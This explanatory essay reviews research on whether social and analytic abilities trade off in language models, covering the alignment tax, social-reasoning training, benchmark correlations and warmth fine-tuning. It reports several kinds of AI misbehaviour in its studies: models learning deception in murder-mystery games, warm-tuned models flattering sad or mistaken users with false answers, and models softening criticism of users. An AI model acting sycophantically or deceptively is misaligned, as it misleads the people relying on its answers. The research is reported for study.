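If the dot product is positive, practice on A also improves B. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and practice on A makes B worse, which researchers call negative transfer.

Suppose a network has two parameters, a social gradient of (3, 1) and an analytic gradient of (−1, 2). The gradients conflict because their dot product is negative (−1). With a small learning rate η, a step on the social task alone reduces the social error by about 10η but increases the analytic error by about η. A step on both tasks together follows the sum of the gradients, (2, 3), and reduces the social error by about 9η and the analytic error by about 4η. Here, training on one task alone makes the skills seem to compete, even though training on a mixture improves both. Mixing doesn't help when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, but a network with billions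 of parameters usually has many ways to improve both skills.

Training a neural network on one task after another can make it lose much of what it learned earlier. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then taught it to add two. It soon lost most of what it had learned about adding one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A network that forgets in this way can often learn both tasks from mixed examples, so the forgetting does not mean that it lacked the capacity for both.

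In 2022 Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks also forget less. Uri Shaham and colleagues (2023) varied the size of models that learned to translate several languages. Severe interference between languages occurred mainly when the model was very small for the amount of training data. Ordinary models with fewer than a billion parameters, a modest size today, largely avoided the problem. Adjusting each language's share of the training examples also reduced interference. Translation is very different from social skill, but the study comes close to the ideal test of a shared-resource trade-off.

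Some developers also divide a model into specialised sub-networks called experts. A component called a router sends each token to a few of them, so a training example mostly changes the experts that handled it. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied works this way and uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for any one token. The router learns how to sort tokens, and developers do not normally assign one expert to people and another to mathematics, so the same expert may handle both.

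### The alignment tax

Developers worry about an "alignment tax", the ability a model loses when they train it to be safe, helpful or pleasant. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to make GPT-3 better at following instructions, and its scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation fell. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training greatly reduced these declines.

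Tiansheng Huang and colleagues reported a much larger loss of capability in *Safety Tax* (2025). They trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on refusals of harmful requests, each preceded by the same short line of reasoning. The model's rate of harmful answers fell from about 60% to under 1%, but its average accuracy on difficult mathematics and science questions fell by about 31 percentage points. When they instead used safety examples with fuller reasoning, accuracy fell by only about 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers about 31% of the time.

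The model had the same number of parameters in both cases, so limited capacity does not explain why one loss was more than four times the other. More likely, the first set of examples taught the model to stop reasoning early, which leaves it little chance of solving a hard mathematics problem.

Whether safety training harms reasoning also depends on the training method. Yihao Xue and Baharan Mirzasoleiman (2025) used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's existing parameters and trains a small number of extra ones. Their models became about as safe as fully fine-tuned models and kept their reasoning ability. If safety training had harmed reasoning because the network had no spare capacity, adding so few parameters should not have solved the problem. Full fine-tuning probably did the damage by overwriting parameters that reasoning depended on.

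Refusing a dangerous request takes little social attunement, so these studies are only indirect evidence about social skill. Fine-tuning for warmth can also lower accuracy, but that could be because the two aims conflict, even if the network has enough capacity for both.

### Training models in social reasoning

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, trained a model on social interaction and then tested it on mathematics. They had copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, play murder-mystery games. Each copy took the part of a character, questioned the others and searched for clues. At the end the characters voted on who the murderer was, and the villagers won if the vote identified the murderer. Otherwise the murderer won.

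The final result of a long game is weak evidence of which remarks helped, so MARO labels everything the winner did as good and everything the loser did as bad. Over many games, useful moves should appear more often among the good examples. MARO also balances the roles so the model doesn't learn mainly from whichever side is easier to play. The table compares the original model with one trained on the more complicated games.

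| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Villagers' interaction skills, as rated by another model | 53.5 | 57.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 37.4% | 42.6% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 55.4% | 59.4% |
| Following instructions, lenient marking | 69.4% | 72.0% |
| Following instructions, strict marking | 66.6% | 67.8% |

Cai and colleagues report typical gains of 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points in mathematics and instruction following, with smaller gains in general knowledge. The complicated games helped mathematics more than the simple ones did. Analytic skill therefore rose with social training in this model, whereas competition for capacity would have lowered it.

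The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The gain on MATH-500 is 26 problems out of 500. If two equally able models made their mistakes independently, they would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. The starting scores are also strangely low. Alibaba, which developed the model, reported that it solves about 92% of GSM8K problems, so in this study it may have been able to solve many problems but failed to give its answers in the expected form. Learning to follow the games' strict rules could therefore raise its mathematics scores without improving its mathematics. Researchers could test whether the social content mattered by training another copy of the model for just as long on a game with equally strict rules but no other players.

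The training also taught deception. Murderers won 42% of the complicated games before training and 59% afterwards, with the trained model playing both sides. Cai and colleagues think earlier safety training had made the original model too honest to play a murderer well. The games taught something closer to skill at handling other minds than to a wish to please them.

The training method also mattered. When Cai and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate the winners of the games, most of its social scores fell. Limited capacity cannot explain the drop, because the same network improved with the other method. Cai and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a Llama model of similar size, but its social scores were mixed and they report no mathematics results for it.

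In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained models more directly on social reasoning. They developed 800 difficult multiple-choice questions about what characters in stories believe, want, feel or mean, and used 700 of them for reinforcement learning. They rewarded the models for right answers and for reasoning that went through the proper stages, relied on evidence in the story and avoided repetition.

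One story describes Grimmo, a robot who lives underground and has never seen the sky or a human. He stretches out his arms and spins, and the reader has to decide whether he is imitating a cloud, a planet, a dancer or a glowing mushroom. The story compares his movement to a dancer's, and the original 8-billion-parameter model chose the dancer. The model trained with all the rewards reasoned that Grimmo could only imitate something he had seen, and chose the mushroom. It found the right answer by ruling out options that contradicted the evidence, which analytic rigor also requires.

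Average accuracy on eight social benchmarks rose from 58% to 69% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 59% to 73% in an 8-billion-parameter model, which did better overall than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. But nearly half of the smaller model's average gain came from a single benchmark, and both models remained worse than the large Llama at understanding white lies.

The models made these gains without extra parameters, so a lack of capacity had not been limiting their social reasoning. Such a large improvement from 700 questions also suggests that training mostly drew on abilities the models already had. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that in models that researchers had given hidden behaviours, fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. But Wu and colleagues' main results cover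 only social benchmarks, so they cannot show whether the training made the models worse at mathematics.

### Where social reasoning sits

If a neural network used separate parts to reason about people and things, growth in one part might leave less capacity for the other. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used a method from brain imaging to look for the parts of language models that support theory of mind. They compared a model's activity on stories that require theory of mind with its activity on similar stories that do not. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model must predict where Tom will look first. In a matching story, a bus timetable goes out of date, and the model must identify what the printed copy shows. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first involves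 a person's false belief.

In each of 20 models, the researchers set to zero the units that responded most differently to the two kinds of story, up to 1% of all units. The models became worse at theory of mind and at pragmatics, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony or a hint. Setting the same number of unresponsive units to zero did less harm. Theory of mind and pragmatics therefore seem to rely on some of the same units.

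That machinery is probably not purely social. Switching off these units harmed entity tracking, the ability to keep track of where objects are as they move, about as much as it harmed the two social skills, but it did not consistently harm reasoning by analogy. Scores on basic language tests did not clearly fall, but the results were too uncertain to show that pragmatics was harmed more than basic language. The clearest effects came from only three of the eight methods the researchers used to select units.

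The overlap with entity tracking makes sense, because a model has to remember where Tom's keys were when he left to know where he will look for them. Training that improves this kind of memory could help with people and objects alike. Gradients could also conflict in the shared units, if social and physical problems pull the same parameters in different directions. Mixing social and physical examples in training would reduce that risk. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no clear difference between smaller and larger models in how much the damage affected either social skill, so extra capacity does not seem to lead models to separate them.

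### Room or training?

In large models, training data and objectives appear to limit social and analytic skill more than capacity does. The strongest evidence is that models of a fixed size gained or lost a lot of skill depending on the examples and rewards their developers used. The evidence that social training leaves analysis unharmed is weaker because it comes mainly from MARO's modest gains in one small model.

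Training time is also limited, but social training can take up very little of it. MARO's more complicated games supplied 4,192 training examples, and each training session took about six hours on four graphics processors. By comparison, Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. A developer that pretrains a model should hardly have to cut back on mathematics training to add social training on MARO's scale.

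Limited capacity is more likely to matter in very small models, such as those that run on a phone. To measure its effect, researchers could train networks of several sizes from scratch with different amounts of social text. They would have to keep the number of analytic examples fixed and replace neutral text with social text. Otherwise, mathematics scores might fall because the networks were trained on fewer analytic examples. If the loss in mathematics were the same at every size, the examples or the rewards would be a more likely cause than limited capacity.

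## Are AI models that reason well also good at understanding people?

A neural network can have enough capacity for both social and analytic skill, but developers may still produce models that are strong in one and weak in the other. Researchers have given many models some of the same tests, so they can compare models much as psychologists compare people.

### The general factor in AI benchmarks

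Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, as people do on intelligence tests. To measure this general factor, researchers often use principal component analysis. They put all the benchmarks on a common scale and find the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variance among models. This sum is the first component. If K benchmarks all have the same positive correlation r with one another, its share of the variance is

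(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With five benchmarks, the share is 20% if r is 0, 60% if r is 0.5, and 100% if r is 1.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reports in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that the first principal component explains about half the variance in scores on benchmarks created since 2023. Coding, competition mathematics and graduate-level science all have positive weights of similar size on this component. Epoch AI also reports that the median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of models is 0.73, or 0.68 when the benchmarks come from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

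The second component is barely distinguishable from noise. It has positive weights for tasks in which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights for vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. When all the weights in the first component are positive, the method forces the second to have both positive and negative weights, so this pattern does not show that skill at agent tasks comes at the expense of mathematics.

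Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. That weakness was gone by December 2026, when Anthropic published a proof by one of its internal models that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

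We would expect better reasoning to bring better social understanding in a deep world, but in a contingent world, models would understand people well only if developers worked on that too.

### Why the general factor may be misleading

Newer models tend to be better at everything, and this alone can produce a general factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) removed this trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so release date explains part of the general factor but far from all of it.

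As in the allocation model, large differences in model size can also make social and analytic scores rise together, even if each developer has to choose between them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large collection of benchmark results appeared to be a proxy for model size.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four models released after September 2024, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. Krakauer acknowledges that the last group is too small for a statistical conclusion. If four models took four unrelated tests, the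 first component would typically explain about 60% of the variance by chance. When he analysed models from all periods together, the share stayed above 90%.

Models released at about the same time also tend to have similar overall ability, and this narrower range weakens the correlations between different abilities. A smaller general factor within each period therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the abilities are becoming less closely related.

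Krakauer reports possible trade-offs between abilities after subtracting the general factor from models' scores on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, and the average was −0.24. The subtraction explains that average. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general factor, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so the average correlation will be about −0.25 regardless of the models' abilities. Difference scores create false trade-offs between people's abilities in a similar way. The pattern of the correlations is more informative than their average. Scores on hard mathematics were still positively correlated with scores on hard science questions, as were scores on school arithmetic with scores on coding.

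These analyses include almost no social tests. They show that a model that is good at science is probably also good at coding, but we need other evidence to learn whether it is good with people.

### Adding social tests

*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia et al., 2025) compared eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The two general benchmarks were MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks. In EQ-Bench, one of the social tests, a model reads an emotional dialogue and rates how strongly a character feels each of four emotions. In the theory-of-mind test, models judge what characters know, for example whether a shopper is likely to know that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy.

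The table gives rank correlations (Kendall's tau). Each one is the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Test | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | +0.93 | +0.86 |
| Pragmatics (irony, hints, metaphor) | +0.93 | +0.86 |
| Emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench) | +0.36 | +0.43 |
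| Theory of mind | +0.29 | +0.36 |
| Predicting and judging behaviour | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| Social common sense | −0.21 | −0.29 |

The models that were best at academic questions were also best at grasping what a speaker means. Their advantage was much smaller in emotional intelligence and theory of mind, and it disappeared in the last two rows of the table. But there were only eight models, which make 28 pairs, and EQ-Bench and MMLU rank 19 of these in the same order and nine in opposite orders. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant, and only those in the first two rows do.

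The choice of models also makes a large difference. When Samuel Paech introduced EQ-Bench in 2023, he reported an ordinary correlation of 0.97 between its scores and MMLU scores. For scores that follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.36 equals an ordinary correlation of about 0.54. That is much lower than Paech's figure but higher than the 0.29 that Bryan and Mayer found between people-centered and thing-centered tests in humans.

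In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in a more natural way. They asked 15 models to play characters in everyday scenes, such as two former colleagues meeting for coffee after one has become much more successful than the other. Each model wrote its character's thoughts, then what the character said or did. Trained annotators compared the results in pairs, without knowing which models had written them.

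Wang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving, because some models that match others on science, coding and agentic benchmarks did much worse in their test. A few such pairs are weak evidence. Even if social intelligence and problem-solving had a correlation of 0.8, we would expect about 21 of the 105 pairs among 15 models to rank in opposite orders on the two skills. The overall ranking also suggests some connection, since GPT-5.1 came first and three fairly small models came last.

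Six of the ten most common topics in their annotators' comments were about how characters behaved, and most of these comments were critical. The models often recognised that a relationship was under strain but did little to repair it. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) similarly found that nine models, including GPT-5, were good at recognising emotions and reasoning about social situations, but that this did not consistently make them good at interacting. Inferring what someone feels resembles other kinds of reasoning, so it may benefit more from general improvements than choosing a tactful reply does.

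Leading models nevertheless do well at choosing between replies written by someone else. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could rank three responses to a social situation from best to worst, and counted an answer only if the whole order matched the experts'. Five leading models averaged 75%, compared with 70% for 14 educated Chinese adults. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored about 79%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71%, close to the human average. Communication was the models' weakest area. The human sample was small, and agreeing with experts about the best reply is easier than handling a real conversation.

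### Does more reasoning make theory of mind worse?

Reasoning models are trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, which has greatly improved their mathematics and coding. If this training also made them worse at understanding people, that would be direct evidence of a trade-off. But *SocialEval* (2025), an early comparison, found that the reasoning model o1 scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on a test of social intelligence, although both scored below the human average.

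*To Think or Not To Think* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison using three theory-of-mind benchmarks. HiToM has stories in which people move an object between containers, leave the room and sometimes deceive one another. Its hardest questions are about what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks. ToMATO uses conversations. In one, a man presses a friend to admit that his restaurant is in trouble, and the model must say how the man feels at that moment. ToMBench covers many kinds of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. The next table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each reasoning model scored than its counterpart.

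| Reasoning model and counterpart | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini and GPT-4o | −6.0 | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| o3 and GPT-4o | +14.0 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | −14.5 | −3.3 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning | −7.7 | −5.7 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning | +9.4 | −1.8 | +2.1 |

The reasoning models scored lower in every pairing on ToMATO, by an average of 2.9 points, and higher in every pairing on ToMBench, by an average of 2.8 points. o3 and GPT-4o nearly tied on ToMATO, as did o4-mini and GPT-4o on ToMBench. On HiToM, the reasoning models scored lower in three pairings and higher in two. The two Qwen comparisons best isolate the effect of reasoning, because the parameters are the same with reasoning on or off. The OpenAI models differ in other ways too, and o4-mini is a smaller model built to be cheap.

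Gong and colleagues also varied o3's reasoning effort. On HiToM, its accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest setting to 69.3% at the highest. Effort made almost no difference on the other two benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were also much longer than its right ones. Gong and colleagues suggest that a model can check each step in mathematics, while in theory of mind, errors build up over a long chain of reasoning, which can also overwrite a correct first impression.

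A limit on the length of the models' output might explain much of this. Gong and colleagues stopped each model after 2,048 tokens wherever the settings allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of English, so the limit may have cut off many of these answers. If the limit also applied to o3's hidden reasoning, o3 would have reached it more often at higher effort. When the researchers made Qwen3-8B stop thinking after 1,500 tokens and answer, its HiToM score rose from 48% to 71%. We would expect this rise whether the model had been reasoning badly for too long or running out of tokens. Repeating the test with a much higher limit would help distinguish the two explanations.

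Overthinking can also hurt models on questions that aren't social. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave models a text version of Raven's matrices, a classic test of abstract patterns. When the questions were multiple-choice, models did better with reasoning switched off. HiToM is as much a logic puzzle as a social test, since solving it mostly means keeping track of who was in the room. Some reasoning clearly helps, because models without built-in reasoning scored higher on HiToM when asked to work step by step. The newest models that Gong and colleagues tested, including o3 and the Qwen3 models, came out in April 2025.

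de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found an advantage for reasoning. They gave Claude the same tests with its reasoning switched on and off. It made no difference to simple false-belief stories, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away, because Claude got them all right either way. Reasoning did help when the researchers changed familiar stories to catch out a model that was relying on memory. On these altered tests, Claude scored 10 points out of 14 with reasoning and 7 without it.

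In one altered story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, although he had packed it himself. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning helps models apply their existing understanding more reliably, rather than giving them a new kind of theory of mind. None of the models fully solved the stories in which the owner could see where the object was, for example because it was on top of a suitcase instead of inside it.

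That failure suggests that models may tend to treat characters as mistaken. De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from a benchmark with both false-belief questions and true-belief questions, in which the character knows where the object is. GPT-4o answered 38.5% of the false-belief questions and 80.5% of the true-belief ones correctly. The reasoning model o1, at its highest effort, answered 97% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 49% of the true-belief ones. Its average was much higher than GPT-4o's, but it often attributed a false belief to a character who knew the truth.

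Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found the same imbalance in 17 open models. Larger models did better on false-belief questions and worse on true-belief ones. The word "thinks" made models more likely to answer that the character was mistaken, and further training for reasoning strengthened this effect. The habit has a sensible basis, since "Alex thinks the shop is open" hints that it may be closed. But on a benchmark made up only of false-belief questions, the habit would be scored as understanding.

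### Expert mathematics and expert persuasion

By late 2026, AI had reached or passed expert level in both mathematics and persuasion. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Three months earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

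Persuasion is an imperfect measure of social understanding. A good canvasser persuades by noticing what a particular donor cares about, but a model can also persuade by producing more relevant facts than any person could remember. In a 2025 study of 19 models, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that packing replies with information made them considerably more persuasive, while tailoring them to the individual added little. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. AI's success at persuasion may therefore come partly from knowledge and fluency rather than from skill at reading people, and it does not show that the models reasoned rigorously.

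Together, these achievements show that current methods can produce AI that is expert at mathematics and AI that is good at influencing people, but not that one model can do both at expert level. The mathematical results came from internal systems, which in OpenAI's case worked in enormous teams, and the persuasion study was finished months earlier. Qi and colleagues' scores are better evidence about single models, since GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are general-purpose systems that people also use for mathematics and coding, though ranking three replies is much easier than proving a famous theorem.

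Even if one model excelled at both reasoning and understanding people, improving one skill could still take training or other resources from the other. An Olympic decathlete can beat nearly everyone at both the shot put and the 1,500 metres, although the muscle that helps in the shot put slows them in the run. The trade-off shows only when they are compared with specialists, who throw further or run faster. A model could likewise outperform every human expert at mathematics and persuasion and still be worse at each than a specialised model built with the same resources.

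## Does training an AI model to be warm make it less accurate?

In most experiments so far, training a model to be warm has made it less accurate, by several percentage points on average, though much of the loss seems avoidable. Developers increasingly use persona training, also called character training, to shape how a model talks. The developer of a companionship app, for example, may fine-tune a general-purpose model to sound like a close friend. Such training mainly changes a model's manner, so it has more to do with the tendency to please people than with skill at understanding them.

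### The warmth experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues tested five models released in 2024, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and facts. The rewritten replies were more informal, expressed more empathy and acknowledged the user's feelings. The researchers trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

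The models then answered 500 questions on each of three subjects (trivia, common misconceptions and medicine) and 125 prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. This was a large change, since the original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. When asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most models reply that it is a hoax, but a warm one might say that coughing "can sometimes provide relief".

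The researchers also gave each question an extra sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model or the stakes. In some versions, the user also stated a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is London." The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals. The figures come from several statistical analyses, so small differences between rows mean little.

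| What the user's message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives much larger figures, 10 to 30 points. The lower end is close to the averages for users who were sad or mistaken. The upper end presumably comes from the worst-affected models and tasks under those conditions, since none of the averages is close to 30. For a plain factual question, 7 points is the better estimate.

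### Lost ability or a conflict of aims?

The warm models did about as well as the originals on school math word problems and on a broad test of academic knowledge, which suggests that warmth training didn't damage their ability to reason. The only exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did.

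Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate whatever the content, so Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). Depending on the model and condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced their extra errors from 7.43 points to 6.99.

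The warm models' errors look more like the result of conflicting aims than of lost ability. The models lost the most accuracy when the truth was unwelcome, either because it contradicted the user or because it might upset someone already sad, as Yoon and colleagues' model of polite speech would predict. Every condition used the same questions, so missing knowledge cannot explain why the models did worse in some conditions than in others.

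The conflict best explains the extra four or five points in those conditions. It explains less well the 7 points that the warm models lost when the user revealed nothing. Someone who asks about coughing and heart attacks may be hoping for a yes, but hardly anyone hopes for a particular answer about which river runs through a capital city. The training may have made the models more accommodating in general, even where nobody needed comfort. It may also have had side effects that had little to do with warmth.

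Models that have had no extra warmth training also hold back unwelcome judgements. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each model saw every post twice, once as a story about a third person and once as a message from the user. In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as a bully from college, says nothing and pushes the others to convict. One model called this highly unethical when the juror was a third person, but gave a much softer reply when the juror was the user.

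Of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out the smallest share of the criticisms it had made of strangers (28%), and a Llama model left out the largest (46%). Changes in the other direction were rare. The models had therefore reached the critical judgement but did not express it. However, the researchers asked for an evaluation only in the third-person version, so the models may have left out some criticism because nobody asked for it.

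Li and colleagues avoided that problem in another part of the experiment by keeping the user's message the same and varying only the information the model had about the user's mood. Most models were more sycophantic when they had this information, especially if the user was lonely or distressed. In Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increase was 17 to 25 percentage points. Often the models avoided giving a verdict rather than openly siding with the user.

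### Warmth or the training data?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training data is the main cause of these declines. They point out that Ibrahim and colleagues never trained a model on the conversations with their original replies, so any harm from the conversations themselves could be mistaken for harm from warmth.

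They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and used them to train two versions of each of three 8-billion-parameter models, one on the original replies and the other on warm rewrites. They also built a second dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely and included mathematics, medical questions and requests for emotional support. They wrote one set of replies to these in a uniformly warm tone and another in a tone fitted to the task, which was direct for mathematics, firm for mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm for people in distress.

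The table shows the change in percentage points from the untrained model. "Facts" is the average of three tests that Ibrahim and colleagues also used, on trivia, misconceptions and medicine. "Honesty" is the score on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. For instance, a user might demand an article proving the Moon landing was a hoax.

| Training examples and tone | Facts: Llama | Facts: Qwen | Facts: DeepSeek | Honesty: Llama | Honesty: Qwen | Honesty: DeepSeek |
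|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, original replies | −4 | −6 | −9 | −16 | +32 | −26 |
| Conversations, warm replies | −6 | −6 | −5 | −8 | +34 | −11 |
| Task examples, warm replies | 0 | −1 | −1 | −23 | −9 | −13 |
| Task examples, tone fitted to the task | −2 | −1 | −3 | −8 | +20 | −6 |

Training on the original replies lowered factual accuracy by about 6 points on average, the same as training on the warm ones. It also lowered the DeepSeek model's score on school mathematics by 27 points, compared with 23 for the warm replies. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to distribution shift, a mismatch between the examples a model trains on and the tasks it later faces. The training conversations were long and rambling, while the tests were mostly single questions. Further training can overwrite skills without using up a network's capacity, as in other cases of the alignment tax.

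With the task examples, the losses in factual accuracy nearly disappeared, even when every reply was warm. Part of the reason may be that several of the examples came from the training portions of the same benchmarks, so the models had already trained on similar questions. But the examples didn't cover the trivia or misconceptions tests, and scores on those didn't fall much either. The second dataset was also less than a third the size of the first, so the training had less opportunity to reduce accuracy.

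The two studies seem to contradict each other. Ibrahim and colleagues found that cold training on these conversations did little harm, while Shi and colleagues found that training on the original replies did a lot. Differences between the models could explain this, because Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on the larger models, and small models seem easier to damage. Shi and colleagues also showed their models about five times as many conversations during training, and the learning rates for the open models in the two studies differed by a factor of two.

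Neither control isolates warmth. Cold replies are short and direct, which may help with factual questions and so offset some damage from the training. The original replies differ from the warm ones in more than tone, because another model rewrote the warm ones. Many of the originals probably came from early versions of ChatGPT, and a newer model could get worse by imitating them. A better control would have the model that wrote the warm replies also rewrite the originals in a neutral tone, then train both small and large models on the results.

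Shi and colleagues make a good case that warmth did not cause most of the factual losses in their small models. Their evidence on sycophancy is weaker, because they did not repeat the tests in which users stated false beliefs about facts. Their own sycophancy test uses questions about philosophy, politics and research, where the user's opinion is often not a factual error. The models also sided with the user more than 93% of the time to begin with, so warmth could hardly have made them more sycophantic.

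They did test emotion, by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to questions from ten benchmarks. These sentences did not clearly hurt the warm versions more than the originals, which is evidence against the idea that sadness always makes warm models less reliable. However, they did disrupt medical reasoning. The original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering the medical question.

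The honesty scores are harder to explain without warmth. Training on the task examples with uniformly warm replies lowered honesty in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. The test has only 125 prompts, so the 9-point drop could be chance, but the 23-point drop almost certainly isn't. Shi and colleagues did not train a version on these examples without changing their tone, so the examples themselves may have contributed. But models trained on the same prompts with a fitted tone scored higher on honesty than the uniformly warm ones in every case, by 7 to 29 points. The fitted replies included firm corrections of mistaken users, so those models were trained to disagree as well as to vary their tone.

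### Where sycophancy comes from

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that one cause is human writing, in which warmth and candour often conflict. People tell white lies, soften bad news and avoid contradicting a friend who is struggling. A model that learns from their writing may learn that affectionate language usually comes with agreement. Training it to sound affectionate could then also make it agree more, even if every reply in the new training examples is accurate.

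The other proposed cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters may prefer a comforting answer to a correct one. They may do so without noticing, because they can tell whether a reply is friendly but may not know whether its medical advice is right. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because it had made the model too sycophantic.

Human ratings don't always make models put comfort first. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) examines replies that comfort people without giving them the help they asked for. In one example, a user has just lost a job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A poor reply tells them to take their time and lean on friends, while a good one also tells them to file for unemployment benefits today. To distinguish them, raters imagined deleting every supportive sentence and judged whether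 a useful answer remained.

After supervised fine-tuning, 52% of the open model OLMo-2's replies to distressed users with a practical problem failed this test. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, the figure fell to 14%. Among 15 models, those that users ranked higher on a public leaderboard tended to fail less often (a correlation of −0.71). But Ariel and Laban found little association between this failing and sycophancy (a reply can praise a bad plan and still explain every step of it), so progress on one may not help with the other.

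The warmth experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, so ratings cannot have caused the change directly. They could still have contributed indirectly, because the models had already been through their developers' training. To test whether ratings or human writing caused the change, researchers could give warmth training to a model that has had only pretraining and to one that has also learned from human preferences. If both became equally sycophantic, human writing would be the more likely cause.

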